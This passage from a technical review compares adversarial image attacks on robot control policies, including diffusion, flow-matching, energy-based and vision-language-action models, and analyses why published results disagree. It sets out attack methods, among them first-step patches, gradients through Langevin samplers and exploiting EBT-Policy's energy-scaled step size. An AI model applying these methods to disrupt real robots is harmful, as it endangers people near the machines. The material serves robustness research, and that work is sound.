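DRIFT normally lets the patch's pixels take any value. When Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel could change from its starting value, the attack success rate was at most 8.2% for limits up to 0.05 and jumped to 97% at 0.1. Greyscale patches needed a limit about twice as large as colour ones. These limits aren't comparable with a limit on changes to the whole image, because the starting patch already covers part of the gripper.

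Tae and Lee interpret the jump as a threshold below which the patch cannot corrupt the first step enough to disrupt the rest. But a gradual increase in the action error could produce the same jump, because a robot can tolerate small errors and still finish the task. Its success rate may stay high until the error crosses some limit, then drop sharply.

The patches transferred poorly between the two models. A 32 × 32 pixel patch optimised for π0 broke only 0.4% of the tasks that π0.5 otherwise solved. A 64 × 64 patch broke 8.9%, barely more than the 6.5% for a random patch of the same size. A patch optimised for π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's tasks. Both models are vulnerable at the first denoising step, but an attacker mostly needs the weights of the particular model to exploit this.

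### Why the two studies disagree

The attacks differ in almost every respect.

| | Kalra and colleagues | Tae and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Diffusion policy | π0 and π0.5 |
| Sampler | DDPM, 100 steps | Flow matching, 10 steps |
| Noise after the start | Fresh noise during sampling | None |
| Perturbation | New one for each frame | One fixed patch |
| Pixel budget | 0.0625 | Unlimited |
| Steps attacked | Last 20 or last 79 | First |

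If the printed condition $k < 80$ is right, there is little disagreement to explain. The late-step attack would begin about a fifth of the way through sampling, and Tae and Lee also succeeded when they attacked steps 2 to 5 of ten. The results conflict only if the attack covered just the last 20 steps, which correspond roughly to steps 8 and 9 of π0. (Even that comparison is loose, because equal positions in two samplers don't imply equal noise levels.)

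A DDPM sampler adds fresh noise as it denoises, which makes the partly denoised actions less predictable and could make it harder to reuse an attack tuned to one denoising path. This is a reason for an attack to avoid the early steps, where the added noise affects many later steps. But flow matching also starts from random noise, and DRIFT still finds a patch that works on new noise samples.

Which denoising steps an attack needs to reach could also depend on the type of perturbation. A per-frame attack can exploit details of a single image, including some that affect only the late steps. A fixed patch has to work across hundreds of images, so it may depend more on the early steps, where the policy determines the broad motion. By the late steps, the partly denoised chunk already shows most of the action, and the network may rely less on the image.

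The choice of loss could even reverse which steps look vulnerable. Return to the ideal policy with one correct action, and suppose the altered image shifts that action by $m$. For the same partly denoised chunk, the predicted velocity and the predicted noise change by

$$\Delta v = \frac{m}{1-\tau}, \qquad \Delta z = -\frac{\tau m}{1-\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the velocity changes by $m$, while the predicted noise doesn't change. At $\tau = 0.9$ the velocity changes by $10m$ and the predicted noise by $9m$. An attacker who measures errors in predicted noise would find nothing to attack at the first step, even though the action shifts by $m$ at both steps. DDPM policies usually predict noise, so their early steps can look unimportant for this reason, which is unrelated to randomness.

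Results from Yin and colleagues suggest that, for some policies, attacks optimised through only the first denoising step are less effective than those optimised through more steps. Their Push-T patches were much weaker when optimised through one DDIM step than through three. In principle, one DDIM step goes straight from pure noise to an action, so optimising through it is close to a first-step attack.

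To separate these causes, an experimenter could train a DDPM policy and a flow-matching policy on the same demonstrations with the same image encoder. Running the DDPM-trained network with both DDPM and deterministic DDIM would isolate the effect of fresh noise, because the weights would stay the same. The experimenter would then attack each policy with per-frame and universal perturbations of the same area and pixel budget, optimised against early, middle or late steps from several random starts. The loss should measure the change in the final action that the network predicts at each step. In the ideal example, that change is $m$ at every noise level, whichever quantity the network was trained to predict.

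If attacks on early denoising steps worked on the DDPM policy with this loss but not with the noise-prediction loss, the original disagreement would come mostly from how the attackers measured success. If they worked under DDIM but failed under DDPM, DDPM's fresh noise would be the likely cause. If late-step attacks on the flow-matching policy worked with per-frame perturbations but not with universal ones, the type of perturbation would explain the difference.

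## Attacking energy-based policies

Diffusion and flow-matching networks output a quantity used to update the action, such as predicted noise or a velocity, and an attacker can target that output. The network in an energy-based policy only scores actions, and a separate search picks the one with the lowest score. In IBC, the main example, the usual search provides no useful gradient, so an attacker has to alter the scores in the hope that this changes the robot's choice. Published attacks of this kind severely reduced the policy's performance when they computed a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation, reused across images, had little effect on the Lift task. This could mean that the policy is robust or that the attack was weak.

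### How IBC finds an action

Florence and colleagues give the following procedure, with these default settings:

1. Draw 16,384 candidate actions at random, spread evenly over roughly the range that the demonstrations cover.
2. Compute each candidate's energy $E$ for the current image, and give it a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$.
3. Draw a new set of 16,384 candidates from the old set, using those probabilities and allowing repeats. A candidate with energy 1 is about seven times as likely to be drawn as one with energy 3.
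4. Add a little Gaussian noise to every candidate, so that repeated ones spread out and explore the area around them. Halve the noise for the next round.
5. Score the new candidates and repeat. After the third scoring, return the candidate with the lowest energy.

The search works well for actions with few dimensions. On a simple test task with 2,000 demonstrations, Florence and colleagues found that it failed beyond five dimensions. Actions in Lift, Can and Square have seven. If the 16,384 initial candidates formed a regular grid over these seven dimensions, each dimension would have only four values. Kalra and colleagues used 1,024 candidates in the first version of their paper, which would give fewer than three values per dimension. Such sparse coverage may partly explain why IBC does so badly on Can and Square even without an attack. In Push-T, where an action is a two-dimensional position,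 1,024 candidates would give 32 values per dimension.

### Why the search blocks an ordinary gradient

The image affects which candidates survive resampling but not their coordinates, which come from random numbers. If an attacker fixes those random numbers and changes the pixels very slightly, all the energies shift a little, but the same candidates almost always survive and the same one is selected, so the robot's action does not change. The derivative of the action with respect to the image is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the action jumps where a different candidate is selected. This leaves end-to-end PGD with no gradient to follow, however fragile the policy is.

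The action with the truly lowest energy, $a^*$, does move smoothly with the image, provided the energy surface is smooth and $a^*$ stays in the same valley. The slope $\nabla_a E$ is zero at the bottom of the valley, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{da^*}{do} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a\,\partial o}$$

The first factor is the inverse of the valley's curvature, and the second measures how much a change in the image tilts the surface. If the curvature is halved, the same tilt moves the valley twice as far. So the policy that the search approximates can be very sensitive to the image even when the gradient computed through the search is zero.

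Florence and colleagues also describe a differentiable alternative, Langevin sampling, which moves each candidate downhill with some added noise:

$$a^{k} = a^{k-1} - \lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_a E(o, a^{k-1}) + \omega^k\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size and $\omega^k$ is Gaussian noise. This search handled 16 dimensions reliably on the same test task. It resembles a denoising sampler, in that the image enters at every step, and the attacker can add up the steps' contributions in the same way. With the notation used earlier for samplers, each step has

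$$B = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a\,\partial o}, \qquad J = I - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a^2}$$

The attacker needs second derivatives of the energy network because the sampler uses first derivatives. Florence and colleagues block gradients through the sampling chain during training, but an attacker with the weights can run the sampler without that block.

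*Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022), which reimplements IBC, distinguishes IBC's update from what it calls "correct" Langevin sampling. The standard rule multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, whereas IBC's multiplies it by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, IBC's noise is ten times smaller, so its update is closer to plain gradient descent and an attacker has less randomness to average over.

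A Langevin search can still leave the attacker without a useful gradient if the network uses ReLU, a common activation function that makes the output piecewise linear. If the layers that combine the action with the image features use ReLU, $\nabla_a E$ is constant within each piece. $B$ is then zero almost everywhere, and the attacker again faces a flat function with jumps. Florence and colleagues used ReLU networks in their one-dimensional examples. The attacker can instead compute gradients on a copy of the network with a smooth activation, then test the perturbation on the original.

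The closest test of a gradient attack through a long Langevin chain comes from image classification. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked a defence that cleans each image with 1,500 Langevin steps on an energy model before classifying it. They trained a version with a smooth activation for this attack. Earlier evaluations approximated the gradient because of memory limits. In Du, Hill and Cai's own test, ordinary backpropagation exceeded the GPU's memory beyond 150 steps.

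At a budget of 8/255, attacks using the approximate gradient reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 49.8%. Exact gradients, computed with checkpointing, reduced it to 6.1%. The image enters that defence only at the start of the chain, as in diffusion-based purification. A Langevin policy uses its observation at every step, so it should be easier to attack in this respect.

### The training loss

IBC learns its energies by contrast. For each recorded action $a$, training draws counter-examples $\tilde a_1, \ldots, \tilde a_N$, typically 256 spread at random over the action range, and minimises the InfoNCE loss:

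$$L = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{e^{-E(o,a)}}{e^{-E(o,a)} + \sum_j e^{-E(o,\tilde a_j)}}$$

This is the ordinary loss of a classifier that has to pick the recorded action out of 257 options. Low-energy counter-examples add the most to it.

The training loss depends only on differences in energy between actions for the same image. If the network adds the same amount $c(o)$ to the energy of every action, the factor $e^{-c(o)}$ cancels and the loss stays the same. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) shows that energies learned by denoising are also determined only up to such an offset, which preserves the ranking of actions in one situation but makes energies from different situations impossible to compare. Training therefore doesn't stop the overall energy level from varying wildly with the image, and an attacker who wants to raise one action's energy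 may find it easiest to raise the energy of every action.

### An attack can succeed on its loss and fail on the robot

Kalra and colleagues differentiate the energy and skip the search. In the first version of their paper, the untargeted attack raises the energy of the action that the policy chose on the clean image. The targeted attack picks an action displaced from the clean one and makes its energy low compared with sampled alternatives. Both need only one backward pass through the energy network per PGD step. (The sign of the update in the printed algorithm contradicts the text, so anyone repeating the attack should check that the loss moves the right way.)

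An example with three actions shows how the first objective can fail. Suppose actions A, B and C have energies 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0 on the clean image, so the policy chooses A. The table shows the possible effects of three perturbations. The loss treats A as the recorded action and B and C as the counter-examples, and the margin is the lower of B's and C's energies minus A's energy.

| Change to the energies | A | B | C | InfoNCE loss | Margin | Choice |
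|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 | A |
| All up by 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 3.50 | 0.67 | 0.20 | A |
| A up by 0.15, B down by 0.15 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 3.00 | 0.82 | −0.10 | B |
| C down by 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | A |

An attack designed only to raise A's energy selects the first perturbation over the second, because 0.5 is more than 0.15. But only the second changes what the robot does.

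The InfoNCE loss ignores the common shift, which makes it a better objective, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a more successful attack. In the last row, making C competitive raises the loss more than the successful attack does, yet the search still returns A. This happens because the loss measures how much probability A has lost in total, while the search returns the single action with the lowest energy.

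The October 2026 version of the paper uses this loss for universal perturbations. The second row of the table shows that increasing the energy of the demonstrator's action is not the same as reducing its probability, but the paper describes the aim as if they were.

Attacking the margin directly would avoid both problems, as long as the rival action is far enough from A for the switch to do harm. Real actions are continuous, so A always has close neighbours with nearly the same energy, and switching to one a millimetre away is harmless. Kalra and colleagues' targeted attack is closer to this approach because it uses a displaced action, chosen in advance, as its target.

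The margin also gives a rough idea of how much the attacker has to achieve. Ji and colleagues prove a bound on how far errors in the energy's slope can distort a comparison between two actions, and the same argument applies to an altered image. If the perturbation changes the slope $\nabla_a E$ by at most $\eta$ at every action, then the energy difference between $a$ and $a'$ changes by at most

$$\eta\,\lVert a - a' \rVert$$

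If actions A and B are 2 units apart, the attacker has to change the slope by at least 0.1 somewhere between them to close an energy gap of 0.2. Raising all the energies equally leaves the slope unchanged, so it cannot change the order of the actions. The bound is only useful to a defender who knows how large $\eta$ can get within the perturbation budget, and no one seems to have measured this for any robot policy.

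### What the attacks did to IBC

The two versions of Kalra and colleagues' paper report quite different experiments. All the attacks in the table use a budget of 0.0625. The Push-T figures are scores and the others are success rates.

| Version | Task | Attack | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Lift | Per-frame | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| February 2025 | Push-T | Per-frame | 0.68 | 0.38 |
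| October 2026 | Lift | Universal | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| October 2026 | Can | Universal | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| October 2026 | Square | Universal | 0.00 | 0.01 |

IBC had almost no success to lose on Can and Square, so only the Lift and Push-T results are informative.

On Lift, the per-frame attack, which did not target the search, removed about 78% of the policy's successes. This is the clearest evidence that IBC is vulnerable. The universal attack removed only about 9%, a drop of 0.07 in success rate. With 150 trials per condition, the 95% margin of error on that drop is about 0.10, even before allowing for differences between random seeds, so the true effect could be zero.

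The policies or the test conditions must have differed between the two versions, because IBC's clean success rate was 0.95 in one and 0.76 in the other. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show that IBC resists universal perturbations but not per-frame ones. IBC's clean performance also varies between research groups. Ji and colleagues got a clean success rate of 0.71 on Lift, with a standard deviation of 0.21 over three seeds, along with 0.31 on Can and 0.10 on Square.

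The other Lift results in the October 2026 version suggest that no perturbation had much effect there. Success was 0.76 with random noise, 0.77 to 0.79 with perturbations made for the four other kinds of policy, and 0.83 with perturbations made for a separately trained IBC policy. That last attack appears to improve the policy, which indicates that these figures are noisy. IBC also kept more of its success than the other policies as the budget rose to 0.125.

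The Push-T results are more confusing, because the first version gives a score of 0.14 under a universal perturbation in one table and 0.63 in another. If 0.14 is right, one fixed pattern lowered the score more than a new one computed for every image. That could happen if the fixed pattern pushes the robot the same way throughout a trial while per-frame perturbations push it in directions that partly cancel, or if the per-frame attack was poorly optimised. If 0.63 is right, the universal attack barely worked. Without knowing which score is correct, it is hard to say anything about universal attacks on IBC in Push-T.

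### Does contrastive sampling provide redundancy?

Kalra and colleagues believe that IBC's resistance on Lift comes from its contrastive sampling, "which provides redundancy against fixed perturbations". Taken literally, this can't describe what happens at run time, because contrastive sampling is part of training. IBC's search at run time does score a thousand or more candidate actions, but it scores them all against the same altered image. The errors in those scores therefore have a common cause, whereas redundancy helps when errors are independent.

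Searching over more candidate actions can bring an attacked policy closer to the wrong action. Suppose the energy of an action $a$ is $(a - o - \delta)^2$, where $o$ is the correct action for the clean image and $\delta$ is the shift that the attack causes. The energy is lowest at $o + \delta$. With ten random candidates, the search lands near this point, and with a thousand it lands almost exactly on it.

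A better version of the explanation would be based on margins. Training against many counter-examples could leave large energy gaps between the right action and distant ones, and a fixed perturbation would have to overcome those gaps across many images. This seems plausible, but it predicts that margins are large on clean images and stay positive under attack. A low success rate on clean images hardly suggests large margins.

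The attack's own objective offers another explanation. The gradient of the InfoNCE loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_o L = \sum_j p_j\,\bigl(\nabla_o E(o,a) - \nabla_o E(o,\tilde a_j)\bigr)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of counter-example $j$. When the policy is confident, every $p_j$ is tiny and so is the gradient. The universal attack adds up the gradients from all the images *before* taking the sign. An image on which the recorded action has probability 0.5 can therefore count for 500 times as much as one on which it has probability 0.999. The perturbation ends up tuned to images where the policy was already unsure, and may do little on the rest. A per-frame attack takes the sign separately for each image, so it doesn't have this problem. That would fit the pattern on Lift, though the difference between the two sets of clean scores means that the pattern itself is uncertain.

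The search could also protect the robot by accident. Suppose the attack creates a deep valley around a bad action, but the valley spans only 10% of each dimension's range. In two dimensions, about 10 of 1,024 random candidates land in it. In seven dimensions, the chance that at least one does is about 0.01%. Later rounds may still find the valley if the surface slopes towards it from far away. If they don't, the robot avoids the bad action only because its search is poor, and the same weakness will make it miss narrow valleys around good actions.

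These explanations could be tested on Push-T by scoring a grid of 100 × 100 positions for a clean image and its altered copy. This takes fewer evaluations than the default search and shows whether the lowest-energy action has moved. If it has moved but the robot still succeeds, either the search missed it or the new action is harmless. If it hasn't moved, a stronger attack on the margin would show whether the energies are hard to change or the InfoNCE objective was the problem. Varying the number of candidates while keeping the perturbation fixed would test the redundancy claim.

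### Newer energy-based policies

IBC is no longer the best energy-based policy. *EBT-Policy* (Davies, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces its random search with gradient descent on the energy. The policy starts from a noisy action chunk and updates it until the gradient is small enough or it has taken 20 steps. On some tasks, two steps are enough. The steps include random noise only during training.

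Training also uses no counter-examples. It runs several steps of the descent, compares the action after each step with the recorded action, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. Davies and colleagues note that the long chains of gradients this creates can explode, so they clip them to keep training stable. An attacker needs nearly the same calculation, extended one stage further back, to the image. EBT-Policy therefore looks well suited to an end-to-end attack, unlike IBC.

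EBT-Policy's robustness claims rest on other evidence. In the simulated Tool-Hang task, the tool sometimes rotated into an unfamiliar position after a failed attempt to hang it. EBT-Policy repositioned the tool and tried again, even though the demonstrations contained no retries. A diffusion policy let go of it instead. Davies and colleagues attribute the recovery to an energy surface that pulls unusual actions back towards demonstrated ones and gives implausible actions a high energy. That may help when the scene is strange but the camera shows it correctly. An attack alters the camera image, which the energy surface depends on, so a perturbation that gives a bad action the lowest energy also makes that action look the most plausible.

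EBT-Policy's advantage over diffusion policies is uncertain even without an attack. In Davies and colleagues' simulated tests, EBT-Policy beat the diffusion policy on Square and Tool-Hang and tied with it on Lift and Can. When Ji and colleagues ran both methods on the same four tasks, the diffusion policy did better on all of them. They also tested IBC and their own method, EnergyFlow, which learns an energy function whose gradient serves as the denoising direction. The table gives success rates in percent. Davies and colleagues report the maximum for each task, while Ji and colleagues report the mean over three seeds.

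| Policy | Tested by | Lift | Can | Square | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | Davies and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 92 | 44 |
| EBT-Policy | Davies and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 98 | 68 |
| Diffusion policy | Ji and colleagues | 100 | 99.2 | 93.5 | 77.2 |
| EBT-Policy | Ji and colleagues | 96.2 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 58.6 |
| EnergyFlow | Ji and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 95.3 | 84.2 |
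| IBC | Ji and colleagues | 70.9 | 30.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 |

Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their diffusion policy did worse than the published original, probably because of different settings. Whichever results are right, both newer policies succeed often enough on Can and Square that an attack could measurably lower their success rates.

Nobody seems to have published a gradient attack on either of them. Ji and colleagues tested EnergyFlow by shifting the starting positions by increasing amounts, and it kept more of its success rate than diffusion and flow-matching policies did. They attribute this to the requirement that the denoising direction be the gradient of a single energy function. That requirement restricts how the output varies with the action, but it doesn't directly limit how the energy function changes with the image.

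Work on related controllers doesn't fill the gap. *ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks on world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. It notes that most earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents targeted either policies without such a model or observations in general.

EBT-Policy may even have a weakness that IBC lacks. Its step size depends on the energy itself:

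$$\alpha = \eta\,e^{E(o,a)}$$

where $\eta$ is now a base step size. Raising every energy by 0.5 made no difference to the three-action example, but here it multiplies each step by 1.65. Gradient descent in a valley of curvature $c$ settles only if $\alpha c$ is below 2. If it was 1.5 on the clean image, the shift raises it to about 2.5, and the action overshoots further with each step. The policy rescales the action before each step, which limits how far it can run away but doesn't bring it back to the right place. An attack on the raw energy, which is nearly useless against IBC's search, might therefore work against EBT-Policy. An attacker could also try to keep the slope above the stopping threshold, so that the policy takes 20 steps where two would have done and the robot reacts late.

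In other respects, EBT-Policy should be easy to attack. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), which introduced the underlying model, reports that the model struggles with data that have many separate modes, probably because training assumes a convex energy surface. If the surface for each image has a single minimum, a small change to the image shifts the action smoothly, so PGD has a gradient to follow.

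The small version of EBT-Policy would also allow an unusually clean comparison with the diffusion policy that Davies and colleagues trained alongside it. The two share an architecture and differ only in the training objective and in whether the network receives the step number. Attacking both end to end, with the same budget and number of PGD steps, would show whether descending an explicit energy surface affects robustness.

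## Do sampling-based policies hold up better than direct ones?

Sampling-based policies have sometimes kept more of their success under attack than policies that output an action in one pass. But this advantage appears mostly on easy tasks, and the experiments differ in so many other ways that sampling may explain little of it. Kalra and colleagues ran the main comparison, and their results changed greatly between two versions of the paper. Large robot models have been compared less often, and two comparisons that include the same pair of models give opposite results.

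### Five policies with the same perturbation budget

Kalra and colleagues compared IBC and the diffusion policy with three direct policies. The simplest is plain behaviour cloning, trained on squared error. LSTM-GMM uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations, and outputs a mixture of bell curves over possible actions. VQ-BET (the Vector-Quantised Behaviour Transformer) turns actions into a learned set of codes, and a transformer predicts which codes fit the observation. Like a diffusion policy, LSTM-GMM and VQ-BET can represent several good actions, but they don't refine the action step by step.

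The October 2026 version of the paper reports 150 trials for each combination of policy and task, with each policy attacked by a universal perturbation at a budget of 0.0625. On Lift, the success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.07 for plain behaviour cloning, from 1.00 to 0.41 for VQ-BET and from 1.00 to 0.47 for the diffusion policy. IBC's success rate fell by only 0.07, possibly because the attack on it was weak. On Can and Square, every policy that could do the task without an attack failed in almost every trial when attacked.

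The diffusion policy's lead over plain behaviour cloning on Lift looks large, but its success rate has a standard deviation of 0.34. If the 150 trials came from three seeds with 50 trials each, as in the paper's first version, chance differences between trials alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07. Something with a larger effect must then have varied between seeds, such as the perturbation. Success rates of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.80, for example, would give roughly the reported mean and spread, and an attacker who made all three perturbations could use the one that reduced success to 0.10.

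With three seeds, the standard error of the diffusion policy's mean is about 0.20. Its lead of 0.06 over VQ-BET is far too small to distinguish from noise. Its lead of 0.40 over plain behaviour cloning is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence with so few seeds.

These results also don't fully agree with the conjecture that random action selection protects a policy. LSTM-GMM also samples its actions at random, from a mixture, yet it kept less of its success on Lift than the diffusion policy did. VQ-BET almost matched the diffusion policy without denoising.

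### The first version of the same study

The February 2025 version had a different title and author order, and quite different results. In *How vulnerable is my policy?*, Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested per-frame and universal attacks at the same budget of 0.0625. The table leaves out IBC. Lift figures are success rates and Push-T figures are scores.

| Policy | Lift, no attack | Lift, per-frame | Lift, universal | Push-T, no attack | Push-T, per-frame | Push-T, universal |
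|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| LSTM-GMM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The diffusion policy has a clear advantage over the direct policies only under the per-frame attack on Push-T, where it kept 26% of its score and they kept at most 14%. Under the universal attack on Lift, it failed every time, as did the direct policies. However, another table in the same paper gives plain behaviour cloning a success rate of 0.21 instead of 0.00 under that attack, so the diffusion policy may have done worse. Under the per-frame attack on Lift, plain behaviour cloning did best of the four policies.

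Patil and colleagues nevertheless concluded that diffusion policies were the most robust of those they tested. They called VQ-BET the most susceptible, and suggested that its discrete codes make its output change abruptly as the image changes. The table gives little support for ranking VQ-BET last, since LSTM-GMM did worse under both per-frame attacks. They also reported that universal perturbations as small as 4/256 (about 0.016) substantially reduced the performance of some policies, including VQ-BET, LSTM-GMM and the diffusion policy.

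Between the two versions, the diffusion policy's success on Lift under a universal attack rose from 0.00 to 0.47. The attack in the later version targets the denoiser's training loss instead of the partly denoised actions, which may have produced weaker perturbations. But VQ-BET has no denoiser, and its success also rose, from 0.00 to 0.41, so the change in loss can't fully explain the increases.

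The policies may also have changed. For the first version, the researchers downloaded the LSTM-GMM, IBC and diffusion policies that Chi and colleagues had released, and trained plain behaviour cloning and VQ-BET themselves. Clean success on Lift differs between the versions for plain behaviour cloning, and differs much more for IBC. Whatever the cause, the diffusion policy's result on the same task and with the same budget changed between versions by about eight times its lead over VQ-BET in the later version.

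### Perturbations made for a different policy

The February 2025 experiments also covered black-box attacks. The next table shows how the diffusion policy performed under universal perturbations made for each of the five policies.

| Perturbation made for | Lift | Can | Square | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Plain behaviour cloning | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
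| LSTM-GMM | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| IBC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| The diffusion policy itself | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Perturbations made for other policies barely affect the diffusion policy on Lift and Square, but two of them more than halve its success on Can. Kalra and colleagues found the same pattern in the October 2026 version.

Another transfer test suggests that denoising does not explain the good results on Lift and Square. Patil and colleagues made perturbations for policies with a ResNet-18 image encoder and tried them on separately trained policies with the larger ResNet-50. On Lift, the perturbation that reduced the ResNet-18 diffusion policy's success rate to 0.00 left the ResNet-50 diffusion policy's at 1.00. Both policies denoise their actions, so denoising can't explain the difference. The perturbation probably exploited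 features that the ResNet-50 encoder had not learned.

VQ-BET shows the same resistance to transferred perturbations. Its success rate was at least 0.94 on Lift whichever other policy the perturbation came from, and 0.98 in the ResNet-50 test. When applied to policies trained on Can, a perturbation made for Lift lowered the diffusion policy's success by 45% but did not lower VQ-BET's.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. The ResNet-50 diffusion policy fell from 0.88 to 0.30 on Can. On Push-T it fell from 0.78 to 0.54, a 31% loss, while the other four policies lost between 53% and 68%. This is some evidence of an advantage, but it comes from one task and an attacker without access to the weights.

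Attacks transferred better in the opposite direction, from the diffusion policy to the others. On Square, perturbations made for the diffusion policy cut the success rates of plain behaviour cloning and LSTM-GMM to 0% and that of VQ-BET to 32%. But those policies were weaker to begin with. Under random noise alone, plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 42% of trials on Square, LSTM-GMM in 36% and VQ-BET in 64%, compared with 98% for the diffusion policy. A smaller disturbance is enough to make a policy fail if it barely manages the task, so some of the diffusion policy's apparent robustness may simply reflect its greater skill.

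### π0 and π0-FAST

Among large robot models, π0 and π0-FAST are the obvious pair to compare because they share a backbone, but π0 uses flow matching and π0-FAST generates tokens. *RobustVLA* reports that π0 succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often than π0-FAST on LIBERO, averaged over 17 kinds of perturbation. π0 also beat OpenVLA, another token-based model, by 27.9 points, but OpenVLA has a different backbone.

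None of the 17 perturbations is a gradient attack on the camera image. Five add noise or errors to the action after the policy has chosen it, one pushes the robot physically, and three reword the instruction. The other eight change the camera image through random noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation, shifting, extra objects and different lighting. An average over all 17 is therefore a poor measure of how the two models respond to an altered image.

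Resistance to random corruption doesn't predict resistance to gradient attacks. When *RobustVLA* added Gaussian noise to the images with a standard deviation of 70 on the 0 to 255 scale (about 0.27 on a 0 to 1 scale), π0 still succeeded in 51.4% of trials, but it fails almost every task under a small patch designed around its sampler.

Even under ordinary disturbances, it isn't settled whether sampling-based or direct policies hold up better. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness benchmark, π0-FAST had a higher success rate than π0 under 17 of 20 perturbations applied while the robot was running. Average success rates were 61.3% for π0-FAST, 33.9% for π0, and 52.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts its actions by direct regression.

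One possible reason for the reversal is that the π0 model in that benchmark was weaker to begin with. Its success rate never exceeded 65%, even under the mildest perturbations, while π0-FAST reached 95%. The perturbations also differ from those in *RobustVLA*. Whatever the reason, an advantage of 5.1 points on one benchmark and a deficit of 27.4 points on another are not evidence that flow matching makes a model more robust.

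### Gradient attacks on different action generators

Nobody seems to have attacked π0 and π0-FAST with gradients under matched conditions, but existing attacks on large models show that token-based models can fail just as completely as flow-matching ones. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) optimised patches to push the output of the token-based OpenVLA as far as possible from the correct action. OpenVLA failed every trial in all four LIBERO suites when the patch was on the robot's arm, and 75.4% of trials when the patch was made to look like a small object in the scene.

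That arm patch and the one that Tae and Lee designed for π0 both caused near-total failure, so they can't show which kind of model is more robust. A comparison would need attacks weak enough that both models still succeed some of the time, using patches of the same size in the same place.

One way to match attacks across policies is to use a loss that does not depend on the action generator, such as EDPA's. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) introduced EDPA in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* and found that OpenVLA was the least robust of the models they attacked.

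These models differ in their encoders and backbones as well as in how they produce actions, which complicates the comparison. A loss that ignores the action generator also misses weaknesses specific to it, and π0 would have seemed fairly robust if it had been judged by EDPA alone.

Published work from 2026 hasn't settled whether sampling makes policies more robust. *UniTexture* (2026) reports that adversarial textures disrupted both OpenVLA and π0.5, and that attacks transferred better in one direction between the models than in the other. This confirms that neither model's way of generating actions is safe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

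There is also a reason to expect the action generator to matter less than one might think. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, compared the visual features of two robot policies on the same images. A single linear map from one policy's features to the other's explained about 65% of their variation. They then proved that a patch that disturbs one model also disturbs the other, if such a map fits well enough:

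$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert - r$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in the features of the attacker's own model, $\Delta g$ is the change in the target's features, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the linear map stretches any direction, and $r$ bounds the change that the map doesn't predict. The action generator doesn't appear in the formula.

However, the guarantee is easy to lose. If $\sigma_{\min} = 0.1$, $\Delta z$ has length 10 and $r = 2$, the right-hand side is −1, and the bound guarantees nothing. $r$ may well be large, since about a third of the variation is unexplained. Even if the target's features move, its action generator may respond only weakly. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report that their patches transfer consistently between models, while Tae and Lee's patches, which targeted one model's denoising, transferred poorly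 between π0 and π0.5.

### How much of the difference comes from sampling

A fair comparison needs equally strong attacks, but the five-policy study used a different loss to attack each policy. The attack on plain behaviour cloning increases the error in the action itself, so a successful perturbation changes the robot's command. The October 2026 attack on the diffusion policy increases its noise-prediction error, which can rise while the final action stays acceptable. Some of the diffusion policy's lead on Lift could therefore come from the attack using a less suitable loss.

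The choice of loss can greatly affect how well an attack works. When Gao and colleagues attacked π0's weights, the attack needed about 100 flipped bits with their best loss. Flipping 1,000 bits chosen with a loss whose gradient starts at zero did no damage, and π0 succeeded in 76.7% of trials, compared with 70% before the attack.

The policies in the February 2025 experiments also controlled the arm in different ways. On the robomimic tasks, the diffusion policy output absolute gripper positions, while the others output movements relative to the current position. Suppose a universal perturbation adds 0.5 cm to every output in the same direction. With absolute positions, the gripper ends up 0.5 cm off. With relative movements, each step adds another 0.5 cm of error. If the policy also corrects 20% of its existing error at each step, the gripper settles 2.5 cm off. This difference alone could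 make a direct policy look more fragile.

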